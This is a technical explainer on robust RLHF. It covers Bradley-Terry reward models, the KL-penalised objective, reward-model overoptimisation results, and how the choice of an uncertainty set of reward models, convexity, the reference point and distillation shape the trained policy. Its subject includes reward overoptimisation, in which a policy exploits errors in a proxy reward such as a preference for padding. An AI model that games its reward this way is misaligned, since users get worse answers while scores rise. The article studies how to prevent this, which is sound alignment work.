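# Choosing the uncertainty set in robust RLHF: target classes of reward models and Bayesian ensembles

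## Why train a language model against a set of reward models instead of one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers suit its users. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then trains to score well. But the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited number of comparisons, and training pushes the language model towards whatever answers it rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Robust versions of RLHF replace the single estimate with a set of plausible reward models and train the language model to do acceptably under all of them. The results depend heavily on which reward models are in the set.

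### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers collect comparisons because judging two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the PRISM dataset. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The comparison records only the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, not how much better the preferred response was or why.

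To get from such choices to scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 0.5 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 62%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only identify differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out.

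The reward model is normally a pretrained language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \; -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The language model being trained is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Its starting point is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a model that has already learned from example answers. RLHF looks for the policy that solves

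$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the average score, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, with strength $\beta$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different.

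This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, put the score inside the logarithm. For each prompt the objective becomes $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second piece does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is at its highest, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

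Small errors in the reward model turn into large errors in the policy because the optimal policy depends exponentially on reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose two responses are equally good and the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5. On comparison data this is a modest mistake, with a predicted preference rate of 62% instead of the true 50%. But with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the overrated response by $e^{5}$, or about 148. Raising $\beta$ shrinks this multiplier but weakens the effect of correct scores just as much.

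*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

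### When the score rises and quality falls

Robust methods are meant to prevent overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. The classic demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because true quality is expensive to measure, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, fitted smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) to 90% of those labels, and optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

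Gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d),$$

with constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the best-of-$n$ formula the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone by $d = a/b$. They had proposed that formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run with $n$ up to 60,000, so this was more than curve-fitting after the fact.

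Two further results from the same study bear on what a remedy could look like. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold rewards. The KL penalty, on the other hand, did not help in the way one might hope: at any given distance from the initial policy, runs with a penalty reached about the same gold reward as runs without. The penalty worked like early stopping, deciding how far along the curve the policy travelled without lifting the curve. (Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.)

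Whether gold reward falls depends on the kind of error in the proxy. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected gold reward would still rise with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues prove this and conclude that a real decline needs either a different distribution of noise or a different kind of error. Some imperfect proxies don't produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant doesn't change how responses are ranked, so picking the best of $n$ by that proxy can't systematically make things worse. Error does damage when it favours particular responses, because optimisation then selects for them.

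Overoptimisation still occurs with newer training algorithms. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a language model of half a billion parameters against a proxy that agreed with a stronger held-out reward model on 85.7% of pairs. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, the held-out score peaked at 1.20 above its starting value, when the proxy score had risen by 2.35. With GRPO, a newer variant that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another, the figures were 1.27 and 2.80. The two reward models need not share a scale, so the gap at the peak is hard to interpret on its own. Better evidence is that every method they tested could deteriorate once the policy had drifted far enough. The models are small, and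 the held-out score comes from another model rather than from people.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward.

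One response to all this is to collect more comparisons. It works, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $s$. They prove that no policy built from $M$ comparisons, and allowed a KL divergence of at most $K$, can gain more than

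$$s\,\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When data is the binding limit, raising that ceiling by about 40% means roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold reward did track $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the slowness is better established than the exact form. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy. Still, if the pattern holds in training, a developer will always be optimising against a reward model with errors worth exploiting, and the question becomes what to do about errors that more data has not yet removed.

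### A set in place of a single estimate

The robust answer is to stop treating $\hat r$ as the truth. Many reward functions explain a finite batch of comparisons about equally well, and they can disagree sharply about responses unlike any that the annotators saw. An uncertainty set $\mathcal{S}$ is a collection of such candidates, against which the policy must do well; many papers call it an ambiguity set. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, write the worst-case objective as

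$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

For each candidate policy, the minimum selects the reward model in the set that gives it the lowest value. The maximum then selects the policy for which that lowest value is highest. The middle term subtracts the reference policy's reward because comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant. Without it, a reward model whose scores were all ten points lower than the others' would always be the worst case, whatever the responses. If the set has a single member, the objective reduces to ordinary RLHF.

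Suppose the reference policy writes a serviceable summary that scores 0, and training could move it towards a tighter summary or a padded one. Reward model A gives the tighter summary 1 and the padded one 3. Reward model B also gives the tighter summary 1, but gives the padded one −2. Ignoring the KL penalty, training on A alone produces the padded summary, which is a gain of 3 if A is correct and a loss of 2 if B is. Training against both produces the tighter summary, which is a gain of 1 under either model. The policy gives up the chance of a larger gain, which depended entirely on A's score for the padded summary.

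If the true reward is in the set, the policy's true value can't be lower than its value under the worst member, so improving the worst case raises a lower bound on the true value. That bound is meaningless if the true reward is outside the set and nothing in the set resembles it.

The phrase "distributionally robust" refers to two easily confused kinds of uncertainty in different papers. Wang and colleagues use it for uncertainty about the reward function. For each prompt, their ambiguity set allows any scores within a chosen distance of the learned ones. They call this "distributionally" robust because the set formally contains probability distributions over reward functions, but they prove that only the average reward under each distribution matters, so the problem reduces to one over a set of reward functions.

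The other kind concerns the data. Here the unknown is which prompts or comparisons the model will meet, and the worst case runs over data distributions $\mathcal{D}$ close to the training distribution $\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mathcal{D}:\, d(\mathcal{D},\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big],$$

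where $d$ measures the distance between distributions and $\rho$ says how large a shift to prepare for. This is the sense in Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. There is still one reward model, $\hat r$, in the formula. If it overrates padding on every prompt, no reweighting of prompts will reveal the fact. The separation is not perfectly clean, since one can also reweight the comparisons before fitting the reward model, as Mandal and colleagues do, and that changes $\hat r$ itself. But a developer worried that annotators' tastes have been misread has a different problem from one worried that users will bring legal questions to a model trained on small talk.

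There are two notable proposals for building a set of reward functions. Fisch and colleagues use a target class, in which the designer selects several reward models that are each a plausible training target. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian ensemble, a reward model with several output heads that each give a mean and a standard deviation for the score.

Mandal and colleagues describe the work of Fisch and colleagues as the closest to their own, but object that "it is unclear how to choose such a target class of reward models". They give no argument for this objection. They then introduce the Bayesian ensembles of Yan and colleagues with the word "Similarly", but don't say whether the objection also applies to these ensembles.

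Fisch and colleagues want the smallest set of reward models that contains a reasonable approximation to the true reward. This is a sensible target, but a designer can't check whether a set meets it, because nobody knows the true reward. Yan and colleagues write that the quality of a worst-case solution depends heavily on modelling the uncertainty set precisely, and that this is hard to do for language models. They give this as one reason for not optimising the worst case alone.

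## How does the choice of set change the trained policy?

Nobody can check a set of reward models against the true reward, but once a designer has chosen a set, they can calculate its effect on the policy. If the set is convex (a condition explained below), training against its worst member is equivalent to ordinary RLHF on a single compromise reward. This reward keeps what the members have in common and cancels out much of the differences between them.

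### The robust policy is optimal for one reward

Write $V(\pi, r)$ for the quantity inside the worst-case objective:

$$V(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

Maximising the lowest $V$ over the set is awkward to do head-on, because the worst reward model changes as the policy changes. Reversing the order makes it easy. If the developer knew the reward before choosing the policy, the problem would be ordinary RLHF, with the solution $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. Rearranged, this says $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_r$. Put that into $V$ and the two $\log Z_r$ terms cancel, as do two copies of the KL penalty, which leaves

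$$\max_\pi V(\pi, r) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

The divergence on the right, called forward KL in this literature, has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the penalty. It averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_r)$ over the reference policy's responses, not the trained policy's. It becomes very large when $\pi_r$ almost never produces a response that the reference policy often produces.

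The most any policy can gain under a reward $r$ is $\beta$ times the forward KL from the reference policy to the optimal policy for $r$. If $r$ gives every response the same score, the optimal policy is the reference policy, so the maximum gain is zero.

Choosing the policy after seeing the reward can never be worse than choosing it before, so $\max_\pi \min_r V \le \min_r \max_\pi V$ for any set. A classical minimax theorem turns this into an equality when $V$ is concave in the policy and linear in the reward, which it is, and the set $\mathcal{S}$ is convex and compact. Convex means that whenever two reward functions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. Compact means, roughly, that the set is bounded and includes its own edge. Then

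$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} V(\pi, r) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}}\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

The robust policy must be $\pi_{r^*}$, where $r^*$ is the minimising reward. The robust policy achieves at least the value in this equation under every reward in the set, including $r^*$, and no policy achieves more than that value under $r^*$. The robust policy is therefore optimal for $r^*$, and the KL penalty makes that optimal policy unique.

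Fisch and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, among the optimal policies for the rewards in the set, the robust policy is the one with the smallest forward KL from the reference policy. This KL measures both how far the policy moves and how much it is guaranteed to gain. Enlarging the set can only lower the KL, so adding reward models for safety can reduce the guaranteed gain and leave the policy closer to the reference.

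### Why the set has to be convex

Fisch and colleagues state the theorem for a finite list of reward models, $\{r^1, \dots, r^k\}$. A finite list of two or more different reward models isn't convex, and the theorem can fail for such lists. A counterexample, which is not in their paper, needs only one prompt and two responses.

Suppose the reference policy produces each of two responses half the time, $\beta = 1$, and the two reward models are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Relative to the reference policy, a policy that gives the first response probability $p$ gains $p - \tfrac12$ under one model and loses the same amount under the other. Its worst-case value is therefore $-|p - \tfrac12|$ minus the KL penalty. This is highest at $p = \tfrac12$, so the robust policy is the reference policy, with value 0. The optimal policy for $(1,0)$ is $(0.73, 0.27)$, and the optimal policy for $(0,1)$ is the reverse.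 Each has a worst-case value of about −0.34. This contradicts the theorem as stated, which implies that one of these two policies is the robust policy. The order of play matters because the value is 0 when the policy is chosen before the reward model and 0.12 when it is chosen after.

The gap in the argument is in the appendix, where the proof exchanges the maximum and the minimum on the grounds that the objective is linear in the reward and "convex in $\pi$". (It is concave in $\pi$, since the KL divergence enters with a minus sign, but this looks like a slip and does not affect the argument.) Linearity in the reward justifies the exchange only if the uncertainty set is convex, and this condition is missing from the proof.

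*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does state the condition, for a softer version of the problem in which any reward function may be the worst case but the objective penalises it for fitting the comparisons badly. It too proves that the policy of the minimising reward solves the max-min problem, assuming that the class of reward functions is compact and that the objective is "convex-like" on it. This means that for any two reward functions and any weighting of them, the class must contain a third under which every policy's value is no higher than the weighted average of its values under the two. A convex class always meets this requirement, but the pair $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ does not, because each model gives policies that favour the response it scores higher a value above the two models' average.

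The repair is cheap. Replace the finite list with all the weighted averages of its members, which mathematicians call the convex hull. Because $V$ is linear in the reward, its lowest value over all these averages always occurs at one of the original members, so the worst-case objective hasn't changed at all. What has changed is the list of candidate policies. In the example it now includes the optimal policy for the equal average $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which is the reference policy, as it should be. With weights $w_i$ on the members, the candidates are

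$$\pi_w \propto \prod_i \pi_{r^i}^{\,w_i},$$

the weighted geometric means of the members' own optimal policies.

The theorem also holds for a finite list if some member is the worst case for its own optimal policy, and for the version of the method with a single target reward model and some tolerance around it. Fisch and colleagues show that softening their constraint admits every reward function whose differences between responses are close, in mean squared error, to those of the target. This set is a ball, so it is convex. With several targets, the set becomes a union of balls, which usually isn't convex.

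### What happens to a disputed answer

An example with two responses is enough to show that the theorem can fail, but showing how an uncertainty set can be useful takes more than two. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer, a padded answer and a bad answer with probability 1/3 each, and keep $\beta = 1$. Reward model A scores them $(1, 3, 0)$, and reward model B scores them $(1, -1, 0)$. Both models score the plain answer 1 point above the bad one, and they differ only on the padded answer.

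The worst-case value in the last column is the lower of $V(\pi, A)$ and $V(\pi, B)$.

| Training objective | Plain | Padded | Bad | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Model A alone | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 | −1.30 |
| Model B alone | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.66 |
| Worst case over A and B | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The robust policy moves probability from the bad answer to the plain one, which both reward models score higher. It keeps the padded answer at exactly its reference probability.

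To derive this from the theorem, we average the two models with weight $w$ on A, which gives the compromise reward $(1,\, 4w - 1,\, 0)$. We then find the $w$ whose optimal policy has the smallest forward KL from the reference policy. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the padded answer must have probability 1/3, which happens at $w \approx 0.41$. The compromise reward is then about $(1, 0.62, 0)$, and ordinary RLHF on it gives the robust policy.

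There is a more direct way to see why the disputed answer stays put. If the policy padded more than the reference policy does, B would be the worst case, and the policy could raise its worst-case value by padding less. If it padded less, A would be the worst case and the reverse would hold. It can only settle where both models report the same gain. In general, whenever the compromise puts weight on two members $r^i$ and $r^j$, the robust policy satisfies

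$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^i - r^j] = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^i - r^j].$$

The average difference between two such members is the same under the robust policy as under the reference policy. Here the difference is $(0, 4, 0)$, so the robust policy must pad with the same probability as the reference policy. The averages are taken over prompts as well as responses, so with many prompts the robust policy may pad more than the reference policy on some and less on others, as long as these deviations cancel on average.

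B's own policy, which nearly stops padding, does so badly in the table because A scores padding as the best response available. The reference policy pads a third of the time, so under A a policy that stops padding loses the reward the reference gets from it. When the reward models disagree about an answer, this form of robust training gives the policy no reason to produce it more or less often than the reference does.

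The example also shows that the missing convexity condition matters. Applied to just A and B, the theorem would select B's policy, because its forward KL from the reference policy is 0.31, compared with 0.74 for A's. A developer who followed the theorem literally would get a worst-case value of −0.66 when 0.08 was available.

### Measuring reward from the reference policy

These results depend on the middle term of $V$, which subtracts the reference policy's reward. Without it, B would be the worst case for every policy, because no response scores higher under B than under A. The worst-case policy would then be B's, $(0.67, 0.09, 0.24)$, and including A in the set would have no effect.

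Adding 10 to every score in B would not change the result of any comparison, but it would make A the worst case for every policy. The worst-case policy would then pad 84% of the time instead of almost never, so its behavior depends on an arbitrary constant.

The problem predates language-model training. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) studies a simulated robot whose designer specified a reward for crossing grass and dirt but forgot that there might be lava. The method infers a distribution over the rewards the designer might have meant, samples from it, and plans the route that does best under the worst sample. The appendix points out that this kind of planning, unlike planning for the average reward, depends on where the zero of the reward lies. If each sampled reward is shifted so that one of two actions is worth zero, the robot will take the other action only if its reward is positive under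 every sample. The zero usually depends on how the designer happened to encode the features, so the rewards need a deliberately chosen reference point.

The choice of reference point determines what the system falls back on when the rewards disagree. Setting the reward at the robot's starting position to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when the samples disagree strongly. Comparing routes with the average behaviour seen in training gave the best results, but *Inverse Reward Design* attributes this to the test maps resembling the training maps and expects the best reference point to vary.

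For language models the algebra is quite explicit. Suppose the objective subtracts the average reward of some other baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and still penalises departure from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The same substitution as before gives

$$\max_\pi V(\pi, r) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\|\pi_r) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Only the first term depends on the reward, so the robust policy is now the candidate closest to the baseline. Fisch and colleagues use the reference policy as the baseline for simplicity and note that any other would work. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the comparison data. Their minimisation becomes the DPO loss plus an imitation loss on those responses, so the policy copies answers that people liked wherever the comparisons don't determine the reward.

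They illustrate this with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison in which a beats b. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c, so c, the worst of the three, may end up with half. Adding the imitation loss puts all the probability on a. The resulting policy is only as good as the preferred responses, which may be poor and have beaten only worse ones.

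Yan and colleagues' worst-case term does not include this subtraction. They train the heads of their reward model with a squared-error loss, which they say keeps the heads' scoring ranges consistent. This should limit constant offsets between heads, but how much depends on how well the training works, whereas the subtraction removes them exactly.

### One worst model, or the worst score for each response

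A simpler way to be cautious is to train the policy on the lowest score that any reward model in the set gives each response. This pointwise minimum is easy to compute, and it is stricter than the worst-case objective, which must score all of a policy's responses with the same reward model.

In the padding example, the pointwise minimum of $(1,3,0)$ and $(1,-1,0)$ is B, so the policy is $(0.67, 0.09, 0.24)$, the same as for the worst case without subtraction. The missing reference point is not the only difference between the pointwise minimum and the worst case, however. If each model's average reward under the reference policy is subtracted first, the pointwise minimum gives about $(0.53, 0.27, 0.20)$. Padding still falls below its reference probability, although one of the two models gives it the highest reward.

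The problem is clearer in an example where the subtraction plays no part. Suppose there are three possible answers, one formal, one informal and one bland, again with reference probability 1/3 each and $\beta = 1$. One reward model scores them $(1, 0, 0.4)$ and the other $(0, 1, 0.4)$. Under either model, a policy that splits its answers evenly between formal and informal averages 0.5, which beats the bland answer's 0.4. The robust policy therefore gives the formal and informal answers probability 0.34 each and the bland one 0.31. The pointwise minimum is $(0, 0, 0.4)$, which scores both the formal and informal answers at 0, although neither model does so, nor does any average of the two. Training on this minimum gives the policy $(0.29, 0.29, 0.43)$ and lowers the average reward under both models, from the reference policy's 0.467 to 0.457.

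Without the reference term, the pointwise minimum is equivalent to an ordinary worst case over a much larger set, in which each response can take its score from a different member of the original set. Two reward models and 20 responses allow about a million combinations. A designer who meant to include only two plausible hypotheses has in effect included all of these combinations, most of which nobody proposed.

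There is also some evidence in favor of taking the worst case separately at each step. *Inverse Reward Design* compared this with taking the worst case over a robot's whole route. The step-by-step version is more conservative, and it was also substantially more robust in the paper's tests. The suggested reason is that the method represents its uncertainty with a limited number of samples. The whole-route version works only if a single sample is pessimistic about every type of terrain, whereas the step-by-step version can rely on a different sample for each type. The same could well be true of a small ensemble of reward models, where one member might penalize padding and another flattery, but none penalizes both. The pointwise minimum compensates for having too few members by combining the penalties of those it has. Whether that is worth the added conservatism depends on how much the set needed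 those combinations.

As with responses, it matters whether scores for different prompts can vary independently. In Wang and colleagues' set they can, so the worst case can be a different reward for every prompt. Fisch and colleagues' objective uses one reward model for all prompts, though in practice they choose the model again for each small batch of training examples.

### Too few members and too many

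Suppose both reward models in the padding example learned from annotators who were impressed by length. Model A still gives $(1, 3, 0)$, but the second model now gives $(1, 2, 0)$. Every weighted average of the two models gives padding a score of at least 2, so the earlier compromise is no longer possible. The robust policy is now the optimal policy for the second model, $(0.24, 0.67, 0.09)$, which pads twice as often as the reference policy. If the true reward is $(1, -1, 0)$, the average reward falls from 0 under the reference policy to −0.42 under the robust policy.

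Training on A alone would have been worse, but the set only reduced the error and gave no way to detect it. The policy got worse even though its worst-case value under the set is positive, which seems to guarantee an improvement. Adding more reward models of this sort would not help, because a hundred models that all score padding between 2 and 3 give the same policy as these two.

Apart from the set, what remains to hold the policy back is the KL penalty, and that turns out to be a kind of robustness too. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising a single reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximising the worst case over a limited set of changes to that reward, with no penalty. In the notation used here,

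$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big] \le 1.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the amount subtracted from each response's score, and it can be at most $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million, this limit is about 1.4. So even ordinary RLHF has an uncertainty set, and that set allows larger reductions for rarer responses.

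Only $\beta$ and the reference policy determine the shape of this set, so it treats two equally rare responses alike, even if hundreds of comparisons support the score of one and the score of the other is pure extrapolation. An explicit set of reward models can treat them differently, provided its members' scores vary for the second response but not for the first.

Adding one model to the set can produce the opposite failure. Suppose the set contains A and B, with scores $(1,3,0)$ and $(1,-1,0)$, and a third model C, with scores $(-1,1,0)$. C is B with the signs reversed, so any change to the policy that gains under B loses exactly as much under C. No change can therefore have a positive worst-case value, and the robust policy is the reference policy. Even the improvement from bad answers to plain ones, on which A and B agreed, is lost, because C scores the plain answer below the bad one.

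The number of models that agree doesn't matter here either. Nine copies of B and one of C would give the same result. Fisch and colleagues warn in general that a set that is too rich forces the policy to be nearly identical to the reference policy. In this example, three models are already too many because of how the third scores plain answers. Adding $(1, 1, 0)$ to A and B, however, would change nothing, since it is their average.

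These cases follow from one rule: the robust policy departs from the reference policy exactly when some shift in probabilities raises the average reward under every member of the set. If there is such a shift, a small enough step in that direction gains more reward than it loses to the KL penalty, because the gain is proportional to the size of the step while the penalty grows with its square. If there isn't, every departure fails to raise the average reward under some member and still incurs the penalty. A set is therefore useful only for what its members agree on. They needn't agree about single responses. The models disagreed about both the formal and the informal answer, but all of them gave an even mixture of the two a higher average reward than the bland answer.

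Even when reward models agree on direction, the scale of their scores affects the policy. Suppose the set contains A and a scaled-down copy of it, $(0.1, 0.3, 0)$. The two rank everything identically, but the copy gives a smaller gain for any improvement, so it is always the worst case. The robust policy is then $(0.32, 0.39, 0.29)$, barely different from the reference policy. Subtracting the reference policy's reward removes differences in level but not in scale. A reward model that has learned very little and gives everything nearly the same score can therefore keep the policy close to the reference almost as strongly as one that contradicts all the others. This is another reason why Yan and colleagues' effort to keep their heads' scores in a common range matters. They describe their robust term as bringing training closer to what would happen under a constant reward, which they consider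 preferable to optimising badly assigned rewards. Under an exactly constant reward, the optimal policy is the reference policy.

How much this hurts the policy in practice is less clear than the arithmetic. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training against the worst reward within a fixed distance of the proxy reached a peak held-out score of 0.79, against 1.20 for plain PPO. They attribute the shortfall to excessive pessimism. Their set is a ball around the learned scores, and their objective has neither a KL penalty nor a subtracted reference reward, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a short list of chosen models. It does show that a worst-case method can do worse than ignoring the uncertainty.

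The rule implies that the members of a set should differ about the errors the designer suspects, such as rewarding padding, and agree, in direction and roughly in scale, about everything the designer is willing to let the policy learn. Fisch and colleagues tried to produce the intended differences by training the members of their ensemble on data with different proportions of longer preferred answers. Agreement is harder to arrange, because reward models trained on different data will also differ in ways nobody intended, and each accidental disagreement can block an improvement to the policy.

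## How is a target class of reward models chosen?

A designer can build a target class around an error they suspect in the reward model, or around groups of people who want different things. Either way, the designer needs to know which error to suspect or which groups to count, and can't learn this from the preference comparisons. The policy also trains against a slightly different class from the one the designer specified, because the training loss that Fisch and colleagues use brings in reward models the designer didn't choose.

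### Matching a policy to a reward model

Every policy is the optimal policy for some reward, its implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Fisch and colleagues use this fact to train a policy by distillation, a general name for fitting one model to the outputs of another. They pick a target reward model $r$ and adjust the policy until differences in its implicit reward match differences in the target's scores:

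$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_1, y_2)}\left[\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}\Big)^2\right].$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and the target scores the first 2 points higher. The loss on this pair is zero when the trained policy produces the first response $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as the second.

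If the training pairs cover every possible response, the only policy with zero loss is the optimal policy for the target, so distillation gives the same policy as reinforcement learning on that target. Real training pairs cover only a tiny fraction of responses, and for the rest, whether the two methods agree depends on how the policy generalises. But distillation is almost as simple as DPO. The developer scores the training responses once, in advance, and needs neither preference labels for the pairs nor fresh samples from the policy.

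Fisch and colleagues turned to distillation because DPO has no finite target. If a response wins its only comparison, the DPO loss keeps falling as that response's reward lead grows without limit, and $\beta$ only slows this down. In the earlier three-response example, half the probability could end up on a response that nobody had compared. Fisch and colleagues prove that nearly all of the probability can end up there if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately. Distillation rules this out because the reward model's finite scores give the policy a target.

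### What the KL term adds to the class

With a class $\mathcal{S}$ of several targets, Fisch and colleagues minimise

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r, \pi) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The minimum looks like the opposite of caution, since it judges the policy by whichever target it already fits best. And with $\gamma = 0$ there would indeed be no caution, because the optimal policy for any member, even the most reckless, has zero loss. All the pessimism comes from the second term. When $\gamma$ is small it breaks the tie in favour of the member whose optimal policy has the smallest forward KL from the reference policy, as their Theorem 2 prescribes. (For a finite list this selects one member's policy, not the compromise that the worst-case objective calls for.)

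A positive $\gamma$ also enlarges the class. The reasoning takes two steps. A policy that minimises the sum of two terms also has the smallest forward KL among all policies whose distillation loss is no greater than its own; call that loss $\lambda$. And each of those policies is optimal for its own implicit reward, which lies within $\lambda$ of some member. So the class in force is

$$\mathcal{S}_\gamma = \bigcup_{r \in \mathcal{S}} \Big\{\tilde r : \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \tilde r(x,y_1) + \tilde r(x,y_2)\big)^2\big] \le \lambda\Big\}.$$

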